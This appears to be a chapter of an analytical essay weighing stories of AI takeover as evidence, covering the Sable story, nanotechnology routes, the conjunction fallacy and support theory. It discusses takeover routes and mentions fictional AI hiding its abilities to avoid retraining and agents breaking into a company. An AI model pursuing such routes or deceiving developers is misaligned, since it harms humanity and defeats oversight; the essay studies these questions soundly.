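The chess analogy shows that people can sometimes know who will win without knowing how. To show that a conflict with AI is one of those cases, Yudkowsky and Soares need their general arguments about the power of intelligence.

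### The purpose of Sable

The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They started the story in the near future because a later setting would have needed more invented technology, not because they are sure the danger is close. They wanted the story to tie together the abstract arguments in the first part of the book, since some readers find a danger more real when they can imagine a particular path to it. They add that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong, and that the arguments in the first part "ultimately carry the case".

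By that account Sable is an illustration. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing, because they would show how many different paths lead to ruin. That would be using stories as samples. They sketch three other ways such a story could begin:

- Researchers find a better way for AI to learn or remember, and the result is a system far more generally intelligent than any before it.
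- Progress stalls for years and people decide that the excitement was a bubble, until somebody finds a new algorithm.
- There is never a breakthrough. AI spreads slowly through the economy, people patch each problem as it appears, and one day AI systems could cut humanity out if they acted together.

These openings differ in useful ways. But even a hundred stories with varied openings would not be a fair sample if their writers all expected the same ending from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares partly recognise this, and they invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, the AI in such stories is either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A reader who doubts the ability claim will not accept the second complaint, because the dispute is about how much power an AI would have.

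Yudkowsky and Soares also say they adjusted the story to suit their readers. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would seem absurd in fiction, and describe their own version as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they explain that they made events especially slow and easy to follow. They think a sudden leap to superintelligence is entirely possible but would have felt less believable. This is sensible storytelling, but because they chose the details partly to be believable, the story's believability is poor evidence for its ending.

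According to the list of questions about the story on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the ending is Yudkowsky and Soares's "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. Someone who objects to the ending is therefore disputing something they believe, which may not be true of someone who objects to the earlier steps in the plot.

Jakub Kraus judged the story largely as a forecast in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), his review of the book for Lawfare. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the time its training ends. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically, and there is no meaningful regulation. When intelligence agencies notice its attacks, they blame human hackers. Kraus found these assumptions unrealistic in 2025 and even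 less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable.

Events in 2026 supported Kraus's point about the story's setting, because capable AI arrived in a world where people tested it and suspected it of wrongdoing. SecureBio tested an OpenAI model before its release, and METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face as the work of AI agents.

The carelessness of people in the Sable story matters to some extent, even if the story is only an illustration. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if people were careful, and a story in which people are careless can't illustrate that. They seem to have recognized this problem, because they say they made Sable's developer fairly careful in some ways to give the AI a challenge. They made it less careful in other ways partly because they think real companies are less careful too.

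Kraus also notes that each obstacle in the story is a chance for people to intervene. Developers could, for instance, take warning signs more seriously or protect their systems better. He adds that by the time a superintelligence appeared, there might be billions of other capable AI agents to resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. That reply depends on how hard it is to give AI the right aims, so the argument that AI could defeat humanity relies partly here on the argument about what AI would want.

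### Paths that people can describe

Nielsen points out that if people can describe a path to catastrophe in detail, then by definition it does not require superhuman intelligence. Writers of attack stories cannot avoid this problem, however careful they are. Novelists have a similar problem when they write characters much cleverer than themselves. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it "an opaque wall across the future".

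If an attack story is detailed enough to check and it holds up, it shows that an AI of roughly human intelligence could win, which is more than a believer in superintelligence needs to show. It also raises the question of why no person or government has already done the same thing. If the story doesn't hold up, its defender can say that a superintelligence would have thought of something better, so the failure of a human plan is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

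Nielsen's "by definition" is a little too strong, because understanding a plan is different from being able to carry it out. Anybody can describe reading every letter posted in a large country on a given day and answering each one thoughtfully by evening, but no human organisation could do it. Karnofsky's argument from numbers relies on plans of this type, in which a skilled person could perform any one action but no human workforce could perform them all, so a story about speed and numbers can be both detailed and beyond human power. The limit Nielsen describes is much more of an obstacle to stories in which the AI wins by a brilliant idea.

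Nielsen lists some limits that we can expect any superintelligence to face. It could not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics, and it probably couldn't solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible computer program whether it will ever stop. These limits rule out some attack stories, but they are too loose to establish how quickly an AI could do laboratory research or how well a country would recover from an attack. Most disagreements about routes are about matters like these.

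### Why an outline is owed

The researcher Carl Shulman, who takes the danger seriously, gives the best argument for asking for stories. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 episode of Patel's podcast, Patel asked him how AI systems could concretely take over. Shulman said that people often fail to discuss the mechanisms in any detail, and that this is a sticking point for some listeners. As a rule of thumb, he said, if something is likely to happen, it should not be very hard to produce coherent rough outlines of how it could go. He compared this to the Monte Carlo method, which estimates the probability of an event by drawing many random cases and counting how often the event occurs.

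Patel answered on Yudkowsky's behalf with the chess argument. A very strong chess program will almost certainly beat you, even though you can't predict the moves it will use to win.

Shulman replied that people can say a great deal about how such a game will go. They know that strong players build a better position and later convert it into captures and checks. Similarly, people can't know which flaw in a computer system an AI would exploit, but they do know something about computer security and about how research and human politics work. They can list strategies, such as hacking or bargaining with human factions, and ask how effective each would be for an AI in that situation. For politics, Shulman suggested asking how much an AI could achieve if it were only as good as effective human politicians, which he regards as a lower bound.

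This seems to be the right standard. An attack story should describe the strategy and give reasons to think each stage could work, but it doesn't need to include the individual moves. This also addresses Nielsen's difficulty, because an outline that assumes only human skill is a minimum, and a more intelligent AI could presumably do better. An outline can also leave out details that would be dangerous to publish.

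Under Shulman's rule, failing to find a story of AI victory is much stronger evidence than finding one. If AI would win half of all possible conflicts, ten picked at random would include at least one AI victory 99.9% of the time, so finding none would be surprising. But writers set out to describe an AI victory and revise until they have one, rather than picking conflicts at random. A determined writer can produce a coherent outline of something very unlikely, such as the same person winning a lottery twice.

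Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a capable writer would manage a coherent outline 95% of the time if AI victory were likely and 70% of the time if it were unlikely. A reader who starts at 50% should move to about 58% after seeing a successful outline, and drop to about 14% if the writer tries hard and fails. Someone who believes the ability claim should therefore provide an outline, mainly because being unable to would be strong evidence against the claim. A successful outline supports the claim only slightly.

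A coherent outline of an attack is better evidence if hostile experts have closely examined each stage and found it plausible, because unlikely stories usually have a weak stage somewhere.

### The charge that the case can't be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, complain that nearly every chapter of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. They see this reliance on stories as a symptom of a deeper fault, which is that the book neither sets out its premises clearly nor offers a theory that data could refute. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence, but they think a theory of how AI training works should predict something about existing systems. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems "functionally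 unfalsifiable".

Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that AI trained by current methods will have aims alien to ours. In the chapter where Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this claim, they count a fictional dialogue of about 800 words, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and almost no research. They also note that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers train AI to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence that idea is implausible.

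Whether or not the example works as an argument about motives, it leaves no doubt that the colleague *could* poison the office. People eat the biscuits because they trust the colleague's intentions. The charge that claims about motives are unfalsifiable therefore doesn't automatically apply to claims about ability.

The ability claim is easy to test in some respects. It implies that AI systems will become good at the skills the routes require, and researchers regularly measure those skills. For example, the 2025 laboratory trial could have found a large benefit to novices but didn't. The claim would look much weaker if AI had stopped improving at breaking into computers or at persuading people.

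However, no experiment can safely test the last stage, keeping control, and defenders of the argument can explain away any disappointing result by saying the AI wasn't "sufficiently capable". They can reduce this problem by naming a level of ability in advance. For instance, they might say they would lower their estimate of the chance that AI could defeat humanity if AI systems outperformed the best human experts at hacking and persuasion but still couldn't hold on to anything important in large, realistic exercises against prepared opponents.

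In the part of the Mechanize essay that bears on ability, Barnett and colleagues argue that there is a wide range between powerless agents and agents that can easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, because nobody could simply switch it off, but it couldn't wipe out humanity either. They expect AI to pass through this middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them. If so, people will get many partial tests of the ability claim before a final one. The attack on Hugging Face looks like an early partial test, since the agents could break into a company but came nowhere near controlling anything that people couldn't take back. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems will still apply to the first AI that is able to defeat humanity, but Kraus thinks they never make clear why they expect such a sharp difference.

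Defenders of the book have also replied that it makes little sense to call a theory untestable without naming a rival, because evidence supports a theory only if it fits that theory better than an alternative. If "AI would defeat us" and "AI would not defeat us" lead to the same predictions about today's systems, then observing those systems can't refute either claim, and optimists aren't entitled to treat the second as the scientific default.

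This reply is right that no single observation contradicts either theory, but it misses that the theories can still be tested against each other. Suppose one engineer thinks a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. If the bridge is still standing after ten years, neither engineer has been logically refuted, but the pessimist gave that result a probability of 35% and the optimist gave it 99%. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely to be right should now give the pessimist about a 26% chance of being right.

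If the pessimistic engineer instead predicts that the bridge will collapse under the first lorry heavier than any that has crossed it so far, ten years without a collapse are no longer evidence against the pessimist or for the optimist, who says it would hold any lorry. The two would do better to measure the strength of the steel than to count safe crossings. For AI, that means measuring the skills each route needs and how well people can detect an attack and recover from it.

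The reply is limited, though, because a theory compatible with almost any observation deserves less credit for fitting one than a theory that the observation could have contradicted. Pessimists and optimists about AI who want credit for being right therefore have to say beforehand what they expect to see.

### The nanotechnology dispute

For many years, Yudkowsky's standard example of how a superintelligence could win was advanced nanotechnology, which he offered as a lower bound on what it could do. The technology seemed physically possible to him, and it would give its owner overwhelming power. A superintelligence could therefore do at least that well, and would probably find something better that no human had thought of.

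In 2023 a computational physicist, who works on simulations at this scale and writes under a pseudonym, found that research on the idea had made little progress. A small collaboration had set out in the early 2000s to build a working molecular-scale factory. It had planned to complete the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial versions by 2030. Nearly all of its published work was theoretical. Its only experimental team abandoned its original line of work after ten months, and the collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without completing the first stage.

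The physicist didn't claim that the technology was impossible, but stressed that "not proven to be impossible" is a long way from inevitable. The physicist guessed that at the pace of research in 2023 it would take at least 60 years, if it ever happened. AI would help less than people imagined, in the physicist's view, because accurate calculations could occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks, and somebody would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment had failed. An AI could perhaps run a fully automated laboratory, but it would first have to get one built without the nanotechnology it was trying to invent.

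Critics most often replied that the essay examined what human researchers were likely to achieve, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about something far more intelligent than any of them. The physicist had limited the discussion of AI to roughly the next decade and assumed that there would be no intelligence explosion. Other critics said that an AI could easily wait weeks for a computation, or that it would not need this particular type of nanotechnology because other technologies could serve the same purpose. The physicist agreed that the essay was about one proposed method and did not debunk the danger from AI as a whole. In a separate exchange, the physicist accused Yudkowsky of exaggerating the weakness of living cells when explaining why nanomachines would outperform them, and Yudkowsky defended his wording as a fair simplification.

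AI has since improved greatly at mathematics and software, so an estimate based on the pace of research in 2023 is probably too cautious about any work that needs only thinking. The objection about experiments has held up better, since the best AI agents were still poor at choosing the next experiment in Reilly and colleagues' September 2026 test.

Yudkowsky and Soares give their later view in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the supplement to the 2025 book. They begin with living cells, which show that tiny machines are possible because they already contain them. Some organisms are in effect microscopic factories that run on sunlight and copy themselves. Evolution is a slow and clumsy designer, so they argue that an intelligent one should be able to do much better. They grant that sceptics are often right that a technology is further away than enthusiasts believe. But they think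 sceptics have a bad record when they say that something will never happen, because one working design is enough to prove them wrong, even after a thousand failures.

The living cell proves that such machinery can exist, but not that an AI could design a far superior version, let alone within months. Nielsen distinguishes whether a devastating technology is physically possible from whether a superintelligence could discover it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the second question is open. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could solve the problem, because they think it mostly requires thinking and don't expect the testing to take very long. The physicist disputes that expectation.

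A technology can serve as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if a superintelligence could almost certainly build it, so a best guess is not enough. The objections of 2023 gave good reason to stop treating nanotechnology as that minimum, though they did not show that it was out of reach.

Yudkowsky and Soares now say that the guess "isn't critical to the argument" and that humanity would lose even in a world without such technology. They write that they deliberately chose a takeover scenario for the book that doesn't assume a general ability to build things atom by atom. According to Kraus's summary, though, machines of this kind do appear late in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares still think a superintelligence would probably have an overwhelming technological advantage.

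A sceptic may suspect that defenders would keep their conclusion no matter which example was refuted. Defenders reply that they always believed something much more intelligent than humans would find a way to win, and that they offered nanotechnology only as an example when people asked for one. They say that refuting it rules out one route but doesn't weaken the general argument.

That answer is partly right, but it goes too far. Unless the general argument is certain, whether its examples hold up is evidence about it. Suppose the world is either fragile, so that half of the routes people propose would work, or robust, so that only a tenth would. Someone who thinks the two equally likely gives the next proposed route a 30% chance of working. The table shows how that estimate should change as experts examine one route after another and find that none would work.

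| Routes refuted so far | Chance that the world is fragile | Chance that the next route would work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |
| 5 | 5% | 12% |

A single refutation changes little, but several together change a lot, even though none of them directly addresses the remaining routes. The effect might be larger in practice than in the table, because people usually propose their strongest examples first. If those fail, the unmentioned ones are unlikely to be better.

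Other considerations make the effect smaller. Several refuted stories may share one flaw, such as needing the same impossible machine, in which case they count as little more than one refutation. The routes that people can think of are also a poor sample of the routes that a superintelligence could think of, so their failure is better evidence about AI of roughly human ability than about AI far beyond it.

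If experts instead examined one route from beginning to end and agreed that it would work, the chance that the world is fragile would rise from 50% to 83%, and the chance that the next route would work would rise from 30% to 43%. Finding that a route is merely difficult, as the physicist did with nanotechnology, should change the figures much less than the table shows.

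## How detail distorts judgements of probability

Anyone who changes their mind about AI because of a story has to judge how likely the story is, and people misjudge this in predictable ways. They often think a detailed story is more likely than one of the events in it, even though the story can't happen without that event. They also give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has mentioned, so a claim stated without details can seem less likely than it should.

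### Linda and the forecasters

Adding a detail can't make a story more probable. Every case in which an AI defeats humanity with an engineered virus is also a case in which an AI defeats humanity, so the version with the virus can't be the likelier one. In general,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

whether or not A and B are independent. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed description more probable than a less detailed one that it implies.

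Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that adding detail to a claim can make it seem more probable. They described a character called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, even though it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

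Tversky and Kahneman think people answer by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the whole description fit her better. When they left out the character sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everybody obeyed the rule. A detail has this effect only if it fits, and people who write stories naturally choose details that fit.

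Experts make the same kind of error about world events. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance both that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

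The invasion made the suspension more believable by giving a reason for it, and a motive can do the same for a crime. In another experiment, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% thought it more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the finding included a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, even though this excluded killings for any other motive.

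Concrete attack stories are full of causes and motives. For example, an AI hides its abilities because its developers would otherwise retrain it, and it makes money because it needs computers. Each explanation makes the next event easier to accept, but it also adds something that has to be true for the whole story to be true.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios make a plan's success look more likely than its failure, even when the two are equally probable. Success looks like a series of likely steps, whereas failure can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely. A reader following an AI's plan from one success to the next may not think of a delivery going to the wrong address or a clerk querying an invoice. Any one such problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large.

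### How people read the question

The main criticism of this research is that people may understand the question differently from how the psychologists meant it. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter statement to mean that Linda isn't a feminist. In ordinary English, "probable" can also mean roughly "plausible", and the feminist bank teller is the more plausible character.

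Tversky and Kahneman tested several of these possibilities. When students rated each statement on a nine-point scale, 82% gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the shorter statement was changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made this error. So the way people read the statements seems to explain only part of the effect.

Misreading the word "probable" can't explain the results of a betting experiment that didn't use it. Students chose a sequence of colours to bet on in 20 rolls of a die, with a $25 prize if their sequence came up. Among the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose a sequence that contained a shorter option, which would have won every time theirs did. Physicians ranking a patient's possible symptoms broke the rule that added detail can't make an outcome more probable 91% of the time on average, and 60 of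 the 62 asked about the question had read it as intended.

Statistical training and changes in wording make these errors less common. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the error about Linda. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error, compared with 11% of those who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other, while critics think it leaves less room for misreading. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke errors, so their percentages don't show how often people make such errors in everyday life.

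Misreading is a weaker explanation of the forecasters' estimates. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one description, so nobody could have inferred from the other version that "suspension" meant "suspension without an invasion".

But because the groups were separate, the forecasters who read about Poland may have given higher estimates because they learned of a danger that the others hadn't considered. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* that people learn from the added detail, so a higher estimate is usually not an error in reasoning.

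This is a good defence of the individual forecasters, but it doesn't make the two averages compatible. A forecaster who gives an invasion followed by a suspension a 0.47% chance should give a suspension from any cause at least that chance. Similarly, a story in which an AI hires people online to do its physical work may draw a reader's attention to a real possibility, and so give them reason to think it more likely that AI could defeat humanity by some route. The mistake is to raise the estimate for the story above the estimate for the general claim.

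### Causes left off the list

A description with too little detail causes a different error. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The diagram had six named branches, such as a flat battery and a faulty ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "other". Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those failures now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but the group gave it only 14%.

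Experienced mechanics also put too little under "other" when branches were missing. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later reported that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate, but still did not fully adjust for what had been left out.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are the only possibilities, the judged probability of A is

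s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

"Unpacking" a description means listing the ways it could come true. In the unpacking effect, the list usually seems better supported than the plain description, although both refer to the same event. This happens because the list reminds people of cases they had forgotten and draws attention to cases they had barely considered.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives "AI would defeat humanity" a support of 1 and "humanity would stop it" a support of 9. The judged chance of defeat is then 1/10, or 10%. If a list of routes to defeat raises the first support to 3, the judged chance rises to 3/12, or 25%. If a similar list of ways to stop an AI then raises the second support to 18, the judged chance falls to 3/21, or about 14%. Both changes can happen without the person learning any new facts.

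Physicians' judgements show effects of about this size. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Some doctors saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Other doctors saw a list with three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same conditions as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, and doctors gave it 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

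Redelmeier and colleagues then asked 52 expert physicians about a man who had had a heart attack. Each physician judged the chance of just one outcome:

| Outcome | Average judged chance |
|---|---|
| Dying in hospital | 14% |
| Leaving hospital but dying within a year | 26% |
| Living for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Living for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Each physician gave too much weight to the outcome the question described and too little to the alternatives it didn't spell out.

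People don't overrate every possibility they are asked about, however. Some medical students estimated the probability that a patient would survive his stay in hospital, and others estimated the probability that the same patient would die there. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. When there are only two possibilities, thinking about one brings the other to mind. The distortion arises when several alternatives are grouped under a heading like "anything else".

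In some later experiments, though, unpacking an event into only unlikely examples lowered its judged probability. An author who illustrates the danger from AI with only its strangest possibilities might therefore make it seem less likely than if they had given no examples.

### What a list of five routes does

Someone who hears only that AI could defeat humanity may picture an army of robots, decide that soldiers could beat it, and dismiss the claim. Listing cyberattack, pathogens, nanotechnology, persuasion and economic capture partly corrects this, but people who see five routes will probably give too little weight to any that aren't listed. Adding "or some other way" is unlikely to solve the remaining problem, since people gave too little weight to "other" causes even for a problem as familiar as a car that won't start.

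The same list can also push an estimate too high. Readers who judge each route separately may overrate every one, as the physicians did. The physicians' mistake is easy to see because their four outcomes were mutually exclusive, yet the probabilities added up to more than 100%. Several routes to defeat could be open at once, so their separate probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%, and the formula for the chance that at least one works never gives an answer above 100%. Readers could therefore overrate every route and still get a combined estimate that looks plausible.

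*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post by a writer called TFD, describes how listing many routes could inflate an estimate. People find moderate probabilities reasonable, so someone who slightly overrates every item on a long list will end up with a very large total. TFD rarely sees anyone calculate that total. More often, people just say that the case is disjunctive and leave the overestimate implicit. If five independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, but a reader gives each one 10% because 2% sounds dismissive, the estimated chance that at least one works rises from just under 10% to 41%.

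How an author divides the routes can also matter. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Pathogens and nanotechnology are separate routes on the usual list, but both come under technology research in Bostrom's list of superpowers. Readers of the longer list may give weapons technology more weight just because it is split in two. But adding detail to the whole diagram, or within some of its branches, had only small effects, so a longer list doesn't always lead to a much higher estimate.

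Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of them alone, as if they were averaging the two. Adding a far-fetched route to a convincing one might therefore weaken the many-routes argument in a reader's mind, although an extra way to lose can't make losing less likely.

These experiments suggest that a list of routes should come with an equally detailed list of obstacles, though they don't show whether readers of the five routes end up too worried or not worried enough. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and think spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis may reduce overconfidence. It is unfair to compare five specific routes with "people would stop it somehow", or a detailed plan for controlling AI with "it might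 escape somehow".

### Burdensome details and multiple stages

Yudkowsky calls the particulars that an author adds to a prediction "burdensome details", because each one adds a risk that the prediction is false. He advises readers to ask how the author knows each detail separately. If somebody predicts that China will reject a treaty and that a nanotechnology arms race will follow, for instance, Yudkowsky asks how they know that the country will be China. Evidence that an arms race is likely doesn't support the detail about China just because both appear in the same story.

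Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this applies to their story about Sable. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that each choice in the story may seem plausible by itself, but a few are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. They tried to reduce the problem by including more than one option at some points in the plot. Sotala listed many alternative scenarios for a similar reason.

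Yudkowsky also thinks that people can take this lesson too far. He describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which somebody divides an event into stages, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a very small number. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

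According to Yudkowsky, estimates of this kind usually go wrong in three ways, which Carlsmith also warns about. People underestimate how much success at the early stages would show, treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it, and avoid extreme probabilities. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

An invented example shows how much the evidence from earlier stages can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 25% chance of being strong, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 75% chance of being weak, with a 35% chance of passing each stage. Before the contest, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%. Multiplying the six 50% chances together gives 1.6%, but the true chance of passing all six stages is 19%, because nearly all the candidates who get through are strong. A candidate who has already passed four stages has an 86% chance of passing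 the last two, rather than the 25% that multiplying would give.

Similarly, an AI that had deceived its developers for a year would probably be better than expected at deceiving the police too. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that this method systematically underestimates the chance of something like an AI takeover, though its author was only about 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct.

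Others doubt that the method is a fallacy. Yudkowsky most harshly criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he had looked for other paths and found none likely enough to matter. He admitted that it is hard to fully imagine that a series of surprising things has already happened. An early version of his estimate had also included so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

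Kaufman objected more broadly that two examples don't show that a method usually fails. Businesses often estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered the top forecasters using the method all the time. Trump's success is also weak evidence against Silver, because a forecaster who is right to give 2% to each of fifty events should expect one of them to happen.

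These objections are persuasive. Multiplying the probabilities of stages is correct if each stage is necessary and each probability takes the earlier stages into account. The errors Yudkowsky lists are in choosing the stages and the numbers. His warning is most useful against critics who treat the plot of an attack story as a list of requirements. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of every event in the Sable story estimates only the chance of that story, and an AI could defeat humanity without most of those events.

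### A procedure for rating a story

A reader can guard against several of these errors by estimating a story's probability in stages, from the general claim to the specific details. The reader can then spot estimates that contradict one another, though this doesn't show that consistent estimates are right.

1. **Rate the general claim before reading the story.** Imagine 1,000 futures in which a sufficiently capable AI tries to defeat humanity, and write down how many times it succeeds. Before settling on a number, list the main ways it might succeed and the main ways people might stop it, in about equal detail, and allow for some that nobody has thought of.
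2. **Rate the route.** Of the same 1,000 futures, count those in which the AI succeeds mainly by the route in the story, such as persuasion. If each success goes under one main route, the routes together can't come to more than the number for the general claim.
3. **Add the details one at a time.** Count the futures that still match the story after each addition. A reader might start with 200 futures in which AI wins, and have 40 left for persuasion, 10 for persuading the leaders of a single government, and fewer than one for the story exactly as written.
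4. **Check that the number never rises.** If it does, either the earlier number was too low or the later one is too high. Raise the earlier number if the detail has revealed a real possibility that the first estimate missed, and lower the later one if the detail has only made the story easier to picture.

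## Whether specific stories persuade people or get dismissed as science fiction

Few readers carefully assess a story in which AI defeats humanity, and a common first reaction is that it sounds like a film. Some writers avoid such stories because they expect to lose their audience, while others think people will never take the danger seriously without one. Experiments can test both predictions, but so far they have tested only parts of them.

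### "It sounds like a film"

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They write that scenarios of hostile takeover "may sound like the plot of science-fiction blockbusters", yet politicians have begun to act on them. They found many bold claims with little support, and they want attention to shift from the worst imaginable outcomes to how institutions already use AI. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the best-known stories about AI come from the imaginations of science fiction writers rather than from the state of the technology. One said that a vivid story makes a risk easy to talk about but doesn't make it the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive.

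People who do worry about takeover have a different reason to avoid exotic stories, since one absurd detail might discredit everything else they say. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want the public to demand AI regulation. They fear that killer robots and charismatic heroes lead audiences to associate takeover with superhero villains rather than serious policy debate.

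A film is not evidence about what AI can do. If someone believes that AI could defeat humanity only because it nearly does in *The Terminator*, pointing this out removes their reason for the belief but doesn't show that the belief is false.

If the reasons for believing in a danger come from elsewhere, such as tests of how well AI breaks into computers, the existence of a film about it changes very little. Writers have imagined so many futures that both real and unreal dangers have appeared in fiction. Suppose films have covered 80% of real technological dangers and 90% of unreal ones. Someone who gave a danger a 50% chance of being real should lower that to 47% after learning of a film about it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, thirty-one years before Hiroshima. In 2022, a story about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would also have sounded like the plot of a film.

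Resemblance to a film is better evidence that a scenario came from fiction when the shared details are ones a film needs and a real attack doesn't, such as a villain with feelings or a struggle that viewers can follow. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers they studied describe uncontrollable AI in terms of consciousness, self-awareness or similar states of mind. An AI needs none of these to break into a computer or outbid people for land, so a reader who finds them in a scenario has some reason to suspect that the idea came from fiction. The same suspicion should apply to comforting details such as a human victory, since people usually win in films because audiences like them to.

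### Warnings that never say how

Other critics complain that people who warn of takeover never explain how it would happen. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", shares these people's worries, but he says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many of them talk about some kind of takeover without "gaming out what that would actually look like". A concrete scenario lets a sceptic point to the event they think would not happen, and other people can then build on the disagreement.

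Lifland also admits that detail provides "more ammo for critics", who can pick out the strangest event and treat it as the author's central claim. Explaining how an attack would work can therefore make the argument sound like fiction, but omitting the mechanism can suggest that there isn't one. Shulman suggests a rough outline as a middle course, but nobody seems to have tested whether audiences prefer it.

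### Experiments on messages about extinction

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, reports some of the earliest tests. In December 2022, 500 American and Dutch adults, split evenly across ten surveys, each read or watched a news item about the danger. Before and after, they listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. On average, 40% of participants ranked AI higher afterwards or listed it for the first time, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

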